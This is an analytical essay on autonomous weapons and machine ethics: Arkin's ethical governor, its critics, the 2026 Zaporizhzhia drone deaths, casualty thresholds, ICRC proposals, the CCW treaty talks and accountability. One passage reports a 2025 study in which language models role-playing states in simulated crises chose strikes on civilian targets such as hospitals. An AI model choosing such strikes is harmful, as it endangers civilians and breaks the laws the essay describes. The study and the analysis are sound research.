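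*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) explains that the law has no middle category for objects that serve both soldiers and civilians. A depot that fuels both tanks and ambulances is a lawful target if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Its civilian use then counts under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

These duties fall on people. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who points out that "only human beings are addressees" of this law. A program can make it easier or harder for a commander to obey the law, but it is still the commander who obeys or breaks it. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes the test for proportionality as whether a reasonable person, using the information available at the time, would have expected excessive harm to civilians. This standard gives commanders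 a great deal of discretion, which makes it awkward to write as code.

### How the governor checks an attack

The governor is named after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that performs them. When the software selects a lethal action, the governor either allows the attack or blocks it entirely.

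Its rules are of two types, prohibitions and obligations. Each rule has a description that people can read and a logical form that the program can check. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural sites has this form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target. If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

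The governor keeps its rules in two stores. The permanent store holds prohibitions from the law of war, and changing it requires "two-key" permission, so nobody can do it alone. The other store holds the rules of engagement, an army's orders about when its units may use force on a particular mission. These rules can add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked area, and they are the only source of obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

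Before the mission, commanders also set a minimum certainty, τ, for each class of target, such as "combatant". The robot's sensors give each possible target a class and a number, λ, for how certain the classification is. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it could move to get a better look.

Once a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the governor checks a proposed attack in this order:

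1. **Identification.** Is λ at least τ? If not, it blocks the attack.
2. **Prohibitions.** Is every active prohibition false? If even one is true, it blocks the attack and reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** Is at least one obligation true? If none is, it blocks the attack.
4. **Weapon and position.** Can the robot hit the target without causing too much other damage?

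In the last step, the program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings for every release position that would work without violating a prohibition, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then looks up whether that total is acceptable for a target of this importance.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage permitted |
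|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage would be too high, the program moves to the next most effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan invented the values in this table for their demonstration, and a real army would have to choose its own.

### Why an attack needs a reason

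The third step makes the mission's purpose part of the rules. Suppose an enemy tank stands alone in a field inside the mission area. The sensors identify it with certainty, and there is no hospital or cemetery for miles. If the orders cover only convoys, the governor blocks the attack, whereas a robot with only a list of prohibitions could fire because none of them applies.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in a companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, that a robot needs an obligation to use lethal force as well as permission: "Permissibility alone is inadequate." The law of war determines what the robot may never attack, and the rules of engagement determine what a given mission requires it to attack. These obligations serve much the same purpose as the demolition robot's work order, which lists the wall it must knock down.

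Unlike the work order, an obligation never lifts a prohibition. If a convoy parks beside a hospital and no weapon could hit it without damaging the hospital, the robot holds its fire whatever its orders require. The rules can't put the robot in a contradiction, because holding fire satisfies every prohibition. Holding fire could still be a terrible choice if the convoy is on its way to attack a village, but the governor gives no weight to deaths that firing would have prevented.

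The governor can still let the robot fire because its prohibitions are narrow. They protect hospitals and cultural sites, for instance, but none forbids risking a civilian's life. The fourth step handles that risk instead. If someone added "never endanger a civilian" to the permanent store, the robot would hardly ever fire.

The obligations also help to establish who is responsible. Before a mission, the operator must read an explanation of each obligation, tick a box to accept it, and confirm that they have been trained in the permanent prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues want a person to have accepted every reason for which the robot may kill. This is a good principle, but a ticked box probably doesn't prove much, since people often accept software licences this way without reading them.

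Another limitation is that the obligation specifies only a kind of target, not the commander's purpose. A commander may want to attack convoys to stop ammunition reaching the front. A convoy driving back empty is still an enemy convoy, so the obligation is true and the governor can permit the attack. As with the drinks system discussed earlier, the governor contains an objective that stands in for the function, and an attack can meet that objective without serving the function.

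### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs. They set the drone's other software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack. The targets had a military necessity of 2, which permits only low collateral damage.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the mission area and the drone has identified them, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

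In the second, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and the orders require an attack on convoys. The program rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, finds one that avoids both, and permits the attack. The bomb may kill anyone in the taxi, which the program classes as acceptable because the collateral damage is low.

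Both results are what the designers intended. They show that the logic works when all the facts are correct, but two hand-made scenarios can't show how often a real drone would make a mistake. The weapon figures were also hypothetical. Under these figures, a GBU-12 could injure civilians up to 2,000 feet away but damage buildings only within 500 feet, so people around an undamaged apartment building could still be injured.

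The scenarios also show how a rule can change when someone translates it into code. The text of the cultural rule forbids attacking cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacking anything nearby. This is more cautious, but it would let enemy soldiers protect themselves by camping beside a cemetery. The text of the hospital rule forbids attacking a civilian hospital in any circumstances, although under the Fourth Geneva Convention a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning. Arkin and colleagues accept that great responsibility falls on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine.

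### Double intention

The search for a weapon and position is supposed to satisfy Michael Walzer's principle of *double intention*. Under the doctrine of double effect, civilian deaths may be permissible if they are a side effect and not excessive. Walzer thought this was too easy on soldiers, who can sincerely regret the deaths and still do nothing to prevent them. He required soldiers to intend both to hit the target and to reduce foreseeable harm to civilians as far as possible, even at some risk to their own side. A bomber crew, for example, might have to fly lower, where its bombs are more accurate but enemy guns are more dangerous.

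The governor partly achieves this. In the convoy scenario, the program changes its plan to spare people unconnected to the target, which is more than double effect strictly requires. It also compares more release positions than a soldier under pressure could.

But the search starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as the damage is acceptable, so it can miss the least harmful attack. In the demonstration's figures, a GBU-12 bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance. If each missile's chance is independent, firing all four Hellfires would succeed about 59% of the time. A Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so the missiles might well have spared the taxi. The program never compared them with the bomb, because one possible death in the taxi was already acceptable.

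The search also leaves out some obvious precautions. It covers where to release a weapon, but not whether to wait until the convoy has driven away from the taxi or to give a warning. Waiting might let the convoy escape, the kind of setback Walzer expects soldiers to accept. He would probably expect more of a drone than of a bomber crew, since flying lower puts only a machine at risk.

A search closer to Walzer's principle would set a minimum chance of success, then pick the weapon, position and moment expected to harm the fewest civilians. Someone would still have to decide how much to lower the chance of success for each life saved.

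### Identifying the target

Everything in the governor depends on correct information about the target. Its designers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. Sharkey (2012) argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that this assumption leaves out most of the problem. The governor has no sensors of its own and cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank, so it relies entirely on systems that other people have yet to build.

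Sharkey points out that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, so better cameras would not fully answer this objection. Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions rely on common sense. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives onto enemy radars. It can recognise a radar signal but can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

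A person's legal status can also change with what they do. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this point against the governor, noting that soldiers who become prisoners gain protection and civilians who join the fighting lose it. A person or a machine has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply.

Arkin's main reply is that the robot need only do better than human soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that noncombatants deserved respectful treatment. A robot would not be angry or want revenge. It could also hold its fire when uncertain, because it need not protect itself, and it could combine information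 from many sensors. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) adopts the same standard but warns that programming a robot to comply with the law may be harder than it first appears.

The best of these arguments is that a robot can hold fire. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that won't stop, while a robot could wait. But the robot will wait when it should only if its estimate of its own certainty is reliable. If it needs 95% certainty to fire and its estimates are accurate, up to one in 20 of the identifications it acts on could be wrong. If the software is overconfident, the true figure could be far higher, and the governor couldn't detect the error.

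The survey is weaker evidence because hitting a prisoner out of anger is a different failure from mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and removing anger does little to prevent the second. An autonomous drone should also be compared with a person operating a similar drone with the same sensors, who is in no more danger than the machine. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow raises the more basic objection that the reply judges weapons only by their results. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to let a machine choose whom to kill will not change their mind because the machine kills fewer civilians.

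Machine vision has improved enormously since 2012, so Sharkey's doubts about what sensors can detect are now much less convincing, but his doubts about the word "civilian" still hold. A camera can show a man carrying a rifle, but in many places a farmer guarding his goats looks the same as a fighter.

### Weighing deaths against advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into two problems. The "easy" one is choosing and aiming a weapon so that fewer civilians die, and the US military already had software for this. In his example of a strike near a school with 200 children, the software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. Sharkey considers this a subjective human judgement, with no common unit for measuring the two.

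The governor's table of necessity levels gives an answer to the hard problem, but whoever labels the target determines that answer. If the fuel depot's military necessity is 3 and the expected harm to the people in the shelter is "medium", the program permits the attack. At level 2 it forbids the same attack. The program contains no justification for rating a depot 3, and at level 5 even "high" collateral damage is acceptable, with no stated limit.

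Another Völkerrechtsblog post defends this general approach. Since an army usually knows where a robot will operate, it could assign values in advance, such as a high military value for a base and a high civilian value for a school. For research purposes, Drinkall similarly assigned each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three past attacks. A strike on an electric power facility counts as 10 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. Drinkall warns that these figures don't account for population density, whether anyone gave a warning, or the time of day. A strike on a school would probably kill far fewer people at midnight than at noon.

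The military side of the comparison changes just as quickly. The depot may be vital in the morning and nearly worthless by evening if the enemy's tanks have withdrawn. Human Rights Watch (2016), arguing for a ban, points out that commanders judge proportionality during operations as well as when they plan them. Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, treats the estimate of collateral damage as only one of three components of the judgement. Software may estimate blast damage very well while people still make the rest of the judgement.

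Numbers still have a place here, though. Every decision by a human commander to strike also implies that some number of deaths was acceptable, and the US military has used explicit numbers. Drinkall reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians counted as high-collateral and needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

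These numbers worked differently from the governor's table. Exceeding the limit sent the decision to someone more senior, and staying below it did not make a strike lawful. A programmer could likewise use the number to decide when the robot must ask a person, without solving the hard problem.

### Who judges the mission

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that it is misleading to compare the software meant to restrain a war robot to the governor of a steam engine. The engine's owner wants the governor to keep the engine at a safe speed, but the robot's designers and operators have a conflict of interest. An army may want its robots to obey the law, but it also wants to win, and it controls the software. Matthias thinks this makes effective control impossible in the design as proposed.

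That conclusion seems too strong, since armies do restrain themselves with their own lawyers and courts martial. But the design by Arkin and colleagues gives some grounds for concern, because it would let people, though never the robot by itself, override a prohibition in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Commanders who are losing a battle may be too quick to decide that they face one. Requiring a named person to accept responsibility for each override discourages abuse but does not prevent it.

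Matthias also objects that the governor's design equates laws and rules of engagement with morality, and leaves out conscience and dissent. The governor checks each attack separately but doesn't check whether the mission is just, so every attack in an unjust invasion could pass. Arkin largely sets aside whether a war is just and concentrates on how soldiers fight it. The law of war also separates these questions, and it applies equally to both sides.

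Arkin and colleagues insist that the robot should refuse unlawful orders, but it can do so only if the order breaks a rule that somebody has encoded. Unlike a soldier, the robot's "ethical governor" cannot refuse an order because it is wrong in a way nobody anticipated. Giving the robot that freedom would also be risky, because its commanders could no longer predict when it would fight or stop. It makes more sense for people to judge the mission, but then the name "ethical governor" overstates the role of a program that only checks whether an attack matches the orders and breaks no listed rule.

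### Later governors and recent attempts

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey, credits the governor as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. Most of its successors do peaceful work. Writing for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin described a version for people with Parkinson's disease, in which a small humanoid robot intervenes when the relationship between patient and caregiver starts to go wrong. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during searches. A group in Bristol had a robot predict the consequences of its actions before choosing one.

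These jobs are easier for a governor because a forbidden area has coordinates, and a robot can apologise for interrupting a conversation unnecessarily. In the same essay, Arkin estimated that such technology was probably a decade or two from being feasible in battle.

Drinkall's 2025 study tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, against the legal principles. Each model played all six countries in 30 simulated crises. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals. Of the 252 actions in each crisis, LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These are small shares, but the correct number is zero, and the list made clear which targets were civilian. A governor could have blocked every one of these strikes with a single prohibition,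 because the simulation always labels a hospital as a hospital.

The most detailed recent proposal is AULA, a system described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). A military planner would write a mission order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that software can check. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom to notify. When an officer approves the order, the rules take effect and the system records who approved them. Before the machine acts, the software allows the action, denies it or refers it to a named commander.

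AULA restricts force to a specific purpose more strictly than the governor does. The machine's authority covers a set area, period and class of targets, and it lapses when those run out, even if nobody can reach the machine to recall it. For some kinds of attack, several officers' systems would each have to approve. This applies the two-key idea to firing the weapon as well as to changing the rules. An unauthorised change to the AI model could also end the machine's authority, because it would no longer be the machine lawyers had reviewed.

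None of this enables a machine to identify a civilian or weigh a death against a military advantage. According to *Warfare* (2026), a legal analysis, it is still disputed whether machines can meet the law's requirements now or ever. Blycha and colleagues illustrate their system with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Referring hard cases to a commander is probably the best answer so far to the problem of proportionality, but it works only while the machine can contact one. In his UNODA essay, Arkin lists lost communications among the reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

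## Autonomous weapons in use, and limits on their targets

An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its commander can't refer a hard case to anyone, so it has to act on the description of its target that people gave it before launch. Specialists call this description the **target profile**, the set of sensor-detectable features that the weapon treats as marking something it may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle and its infrared or radar signature, speed and direction.

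Autonomous weapons vary widely in their hardware, but they all apply force when sensor readings match a certain pattern. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, therefore proposed in *Target profiles* (2020) that rules regulate this pattern, the target profile. A land mine has one of the crudest profiles, a certain weight pressing on it, which either a soldier or a child may match. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It doesn't count a drone that only locks on to a vehicle its operator has picked out, because a person has chosen that target.

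### A category in place of a decision

A target profile describes a category, such as "fuel tanks". A commander who orders a strike on a fuel depot has usually decided to hit that particular depot on a particular night because, for example, the enemy's armour refuels there and the shelter next door is empty. Either reason can stop being true while the tanks look the same to a camera.

The law of war requires an attacker to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, describes a dispute over how specific the objective must be, in which some lawyers argue that a class of targets is enough. The ICRC treats each strike on a target the weapon selects as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time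 while it is active.

A commander's advance judgement that an attack will be lawful is harder to make when the weapon covers a larger area or the mission lasts longer. Suppose that in any hour there is a 5% chance of a change at a fuel site, such as refugees moving in, that would make attacking it unlawful. If the commander sends a weapon to one site for one hour, there is a 5% chance that the judgement will be out of date. If the weapon may search ten such sites for six hours, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one site will have changed is about 95%.

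### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail.

The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), flying in a group of about six. Investigators believe an operator programmed it to fly to the gas station, where its software was supposed to pick the final target from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise, which reportedly included propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station and never reached a tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata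 três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel.

There is fairly strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Investigators found cameras on them but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. The evidence that software chose the target is weaker, since a drone with no antenna could be following a fixed route. That evidence comes from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed what it had been trained to attack.

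All of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the New York Times article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia said it does not sell the part in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing the more autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

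### Goal, bystanders or perception

The drone hit a building that it should have avoided, and the most obvious failure was in its perception or steering. If it had flown perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a gas station with people sheltering close by, and might well have killed more of them. Better perception of walls would have helped the drone carry out a task that was itself dangerous to everyone there.

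A rule about bystanders might have helped, but only if it took effect before the drone approved a strike. The accounts of the code mention objects to attack but nothing to avoid, though the software may still have had such a rule. A rule like those in Arkin's governor would have made the software check for people before approving a strike on a tank, but this drone crashed before that step. The rule would have had to keep the warhead disarmed until the software had confirmed both the target and the absence of people, or make the drone turn away from any occupied place. Either version requires software that can recognise people under a roof or behind a wall, where a camera often can't see them.

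The choice of target seems to be the most serious problem. Propane at a gas station is civilian property unless it contributes to military action, and neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any military use of this station. If there was none, the plan itself was unlawful, and software that found the tanks every time would only have carried it out more reliably. If Russian forces did have evidence of military use, they still had to consider who was likely to be at a gas station in a city, which a person could have done before launch without any new technology.

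In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim." Perhaps nobody did. The operators would have launched the same drone at an empty station, so by the counterfactual test for intention, they probably intended only to destroy the tanks. The doctrine of double effect would still require a proportionate reason for the attack.

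### The test near Bakhmut

The other Ukrainian case is older and much less well established. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI, and attacked without human input. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says at least two soldiers were killed.

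The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes such drones and could gain from the publicity. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) therefore presents it as a manufacturer's assertion. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no reported deaths.

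AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy describing what the drones did: "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said that his company has not repeated the trial and that there was no video link. Without one, it is hard to know whether any of the people the drones hit were wounded or trying to surrender.

If his account is accurate, the target profile was close to "anything in this area". The drones did not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the people who launched them had assumed that only soldiers were there. That may often be true on an active front line, but civilians are then protected only by the boundary on the map. The boundary also does not protect a soldier inside it who has dropped his rifle.

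In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a data link, although it didn't establish that they had killed anyone in that mode. Some headlines called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, which is doubtful because mines, which are also autonomous, have killed people for well over a century.

### Civilian deaths as a number

Thresholds like the one of 30 deaths used in Iraq are part of an American procedure for estimating collateral damage, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction.

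The procedure has five levels. At the lowest, planners check whether any civilian buildings or other protected objects lie within the weapon's danger area. If so, they consider more precise weapons, different fuses and different angles of attack, and go up a level each time the risk remains. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties using tables of how many people are usually in a given type of building by day or by night. If the estimate exceeds the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" in the rules of engagement, a more senior commander makes the decision.

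According to the instruction, the method doesn't account for civilians who happen to be passing or for secondary explosions, which planners cannot predict consistently. At the fuel depot, a low official estimate could therefore miss most of the danger to the people in the shelter.

The cut-off value has varied from war to war. In 2016 USA Today reported that commanders fighting Islamic State could, in certain areas, approve strikes that put up to ten civilians at risk.

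The figures reported for Israeli strikes in Gaza are higher. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter it attacked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. An AI system called Lavender had marked many of the junior fighters, and one officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike.

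In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli military order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the army removed that daily limit two days later.

The Israeli military disputed much of the +972 report. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, that analysts examined each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It told the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It gave no alternative figures in these replies, so outsiders cannot check either account against the orders.

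Like any limit on single acts, a limit of 20 people per strike does not cap the total, since 25 strikes at the limit would put 500 people at risk. The short-lived daily limit applied to the campaign as a whole. Officers may also come to treat the number as permission. A strike that endangers 19 people to kill one junior fighter is within the limit, even though it may be grossly disproportionate.

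Speed makes it harder for a person to catch such cases. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that people tend to trust automated systems, especially when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as most soldiers are. With an autonomous drone, no person makes even a hurried check. A casualty limit in the drone's software would be useless unless the drone could count the people near its target, so the limit has to restrict where and when people launch it.

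### What the proposed limits would have changed

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026) that the ban needs to cover weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people.

Its main reason for singling out people is that a person's legal status can change quickly, an objection critics also raised against Arkin's governor. A target profile can't cover all the ways people move and behave when they surrender, are wounded or join the fighting. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might also obtain such weapons.

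Among objects, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These remain military however they are used. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route.

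The table applies each proposed limit to the strike in Zaporizhzhia, taking the reported facts as correct.

| Proposed limit | Likely effect in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Might have kept an experimental drone out of a city, depending on its test results |
| No weapons that target people | None, because the drone was looking for tanks |
| Only military objectives by nature | Would have ruled out the attack, since propane tanks at a gas station are not military by nature |
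| No use where civilians are present | Would have ruled out the attack |
| Limited area | Little, because the operator had already chosen one gas station |
| Limited duration | Little, unless the limit was shorter than the flight |
| Limited scale | Fewer drones, but a single drone killed all three people |
| Human supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon | Would have ruled out a drone with no antenna |

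The limits that would have made the most difference concern what the weapon attacks, who is nearby and whether anyone can call it off. Limits on area and duration matter more for a weapon that roams. They would have restricted the drones near Bakhmut, whose target profile apparently excluded nothing, and the ban on targeting people would have prohibited that test altogether.

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would let an army send an autonomous weapon against tanks, but not against a civilian depot that supplies them with fuel, even if the depot were a lawful target and nobody was near it. A person would have to select the depot, as people do now. The restriction isn't enough by itself, since a tank may be beside a school. The ICRC therefore combines it with the limit on civilian presence.

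Many militaries already work roughly within these limits. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. This shows that such limits are practical for defending a ship. It is weaker evidence that militaries would accept them for attack drones, because jamming, which can cut the operator's link to a drone, is one of the main reasons for making those drones autonomous. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to lead militaries to use these weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places.

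### The treaty talks of 2026

States have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Its expert group spent three years on a text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in a version from December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will reports that in September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

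The draft circulated in July 2026 would have prohibited using such weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, specific measures to achieve them, and tests in realistic conditions. The ICRC considered the draft strong enough to start negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature. That provision is among the few that would clearly have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia strike.

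The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted version heavily watered down. Some states accepted it on the understanding that it changed nothing. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and that the text should not be the basis for a treaty.

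The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news site Jurist. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated decisions about targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

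The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Small Wars Journal attributes the major powers' resistance to a wish to keep their flexibility and military advantage.

The Russian argument is partly right. If the gas station had no military use, attacking it was already illegal, and a new treaty would only have repeated the ban. But existing law leaves each commander to decide whether a category is specific enough and whether an area is likely to be clear of civilians. A rule that autonomous weapons may attack only military objectives by nature would leave much less to judgement, and investigators could check compliance by reading the code, as the Ukrainians did. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if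 Russia had refused, the rule would not have applied to its drones in Zaporizhzhia.

Løvold describes how the wording weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

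Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter because no single state could veto it, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

### The American directive

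Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, sets US rules for autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

One of the directive's requirements resembles the proposed limits on area and duration. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A drone with no antenna can't receive instructions, so its software would have to stop the attack. The directive sets no maximum time or area, and it doesn't restrict these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

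The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover very different practices. A person might approve each target in one case, and in another approve only a profile and an area before launch. Small Wars Journal recommends that the department state more clearly when humans may leave the loop, particularly where the enemy is jamming communications. France takes a firmer position on paper. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reports that it bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", so the same flexible word returns. (Some AI companies set limits of their own on military uses of their models.)

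### Who answers for the deaths

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concludes that none of them could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong target, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does. The officer's orders did not determine the machine's choice. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he considers it unethical to use such weapons. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a *responsibility gap*, a phrase that Matthias, the critic of Arkin's governor, introduced in 2004.

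The usual reply is that commanders remain liable for what they launch. The ICRC holds that a person always makes the decision to attack, even when a machine performs the technical steps, and remains accountable for the attack's lawfulness. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do has a duty not to launch it. On this view, a commander who launches it anyway is to blame, whereas Sparrow treats the unpredictability as an excuse.

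The reply works well for Zaporizhzhia. People chose the gas station, the day and a drone that was still experimental. Sparrow was concerned with machines that act for their own reasons, and software that searches for propane tanks is far simpler. The software's choice among the tanks at the station made little moral difference.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that a duty is of limited use if no court can enforce it. International criminal law generally requires intent connected to a particular attack, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably after losing contact. Evidence would also be hard to get, since a drone without a data link sends back no record of what its sensors detected. He would therefore place enforceable obligations on states and make the companies that build the systems liable.

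The problem of proof looks easier to solve than the problem of intent. Ukrainian investigators learned what the Molniya drones were searching for because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Armies could create this kind of evidence deliberately by keeping a copy of the target profile, the permitted area and the name of the officer who approved them before each launch. The record would show what a person had told the drone to destroy and whether that person had any reason to expect people nearby, though not what the drone detected in its last seconds.

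## General-purpose AI models given harmful tasks

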